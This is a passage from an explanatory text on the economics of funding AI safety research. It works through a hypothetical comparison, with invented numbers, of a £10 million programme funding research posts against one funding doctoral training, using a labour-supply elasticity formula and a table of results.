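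These figures cover papers by all researchers, so they don't show what companies neglect. A topic may also be rare because it is unimportant or because outsiders can't get the data. Lack of data is a likely reason there are so few studies of deployed systems, and a grant won't fix that unless companies also give access. Applicants can evade the condition by describing their usual work in the funder's language. A funder should therefore compare proposals with applicants' earlier papers and, as the NIH's targeted grants showed, expect to pay more for a real change of direction.

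### Choosing between two £10 million programmes

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a government has £10 million for safety research and can either create posts or train people.

The *posts programme* pays for ten researchers for five years, at £200,000 a year each including compute. It buys 50 years of research.

The *training programme* pays for 50 doctorates at £200,000 each. Of the students, 30 would have entered safety research anyway and 10 choose other work afterwards, which leaves 10 additional candidates for safety jobs. If each works for five years within the period the government cares about, they also offer 50 years of research.

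How much of this is new depends on the supply elasticity, e. By the earlier formula, the share of the new posts that add a researcher is e/(e + s·d), with s now covering every employer that responds to changes in pay. For training, the effect is reversed. Extra candidates hold down pay, so employers create more posts, but some other people no longer find the field attractive:

share of extra candidates who enlarge the field = s·d/(e + s·d)

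The two shares add up to 1, so the conditions that make one programme effective make the other ineffective. The results below use s = 0.9 and d = 1.

| Supply elasticity (e) | Years of research added by posts | Years of research added by training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 34 | 16 |

When researchers are hard to find, subsidised safety research posts mostly draw people from other safety teams, so subsidising training is far better. Subsidising posts is the better choice when many good people would join for slightly higher pay, because the shortage is then of jobs.

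Safety research can recruit from the rest of AI, so funding posts may be the better choice for people who can switch quickly. For leaders of large projects, the elasticity is probably close to zero. Funding training ranks highest in the calculation in that case, but the calculation treats all researchers as interchangeable, and a new doctorate doesn't prepare someone to lead a large project.

The posts also produce research sooner, during the first five years, when most of the students have not yet finished. If the government thinks a year of safety research will be worth only half as much once the students finish, because the most important decisions about AI will already have been made, the value of the training programme halves. At an elasticity of 0.5, posts would then be slightly ahead, by 18 to 16.
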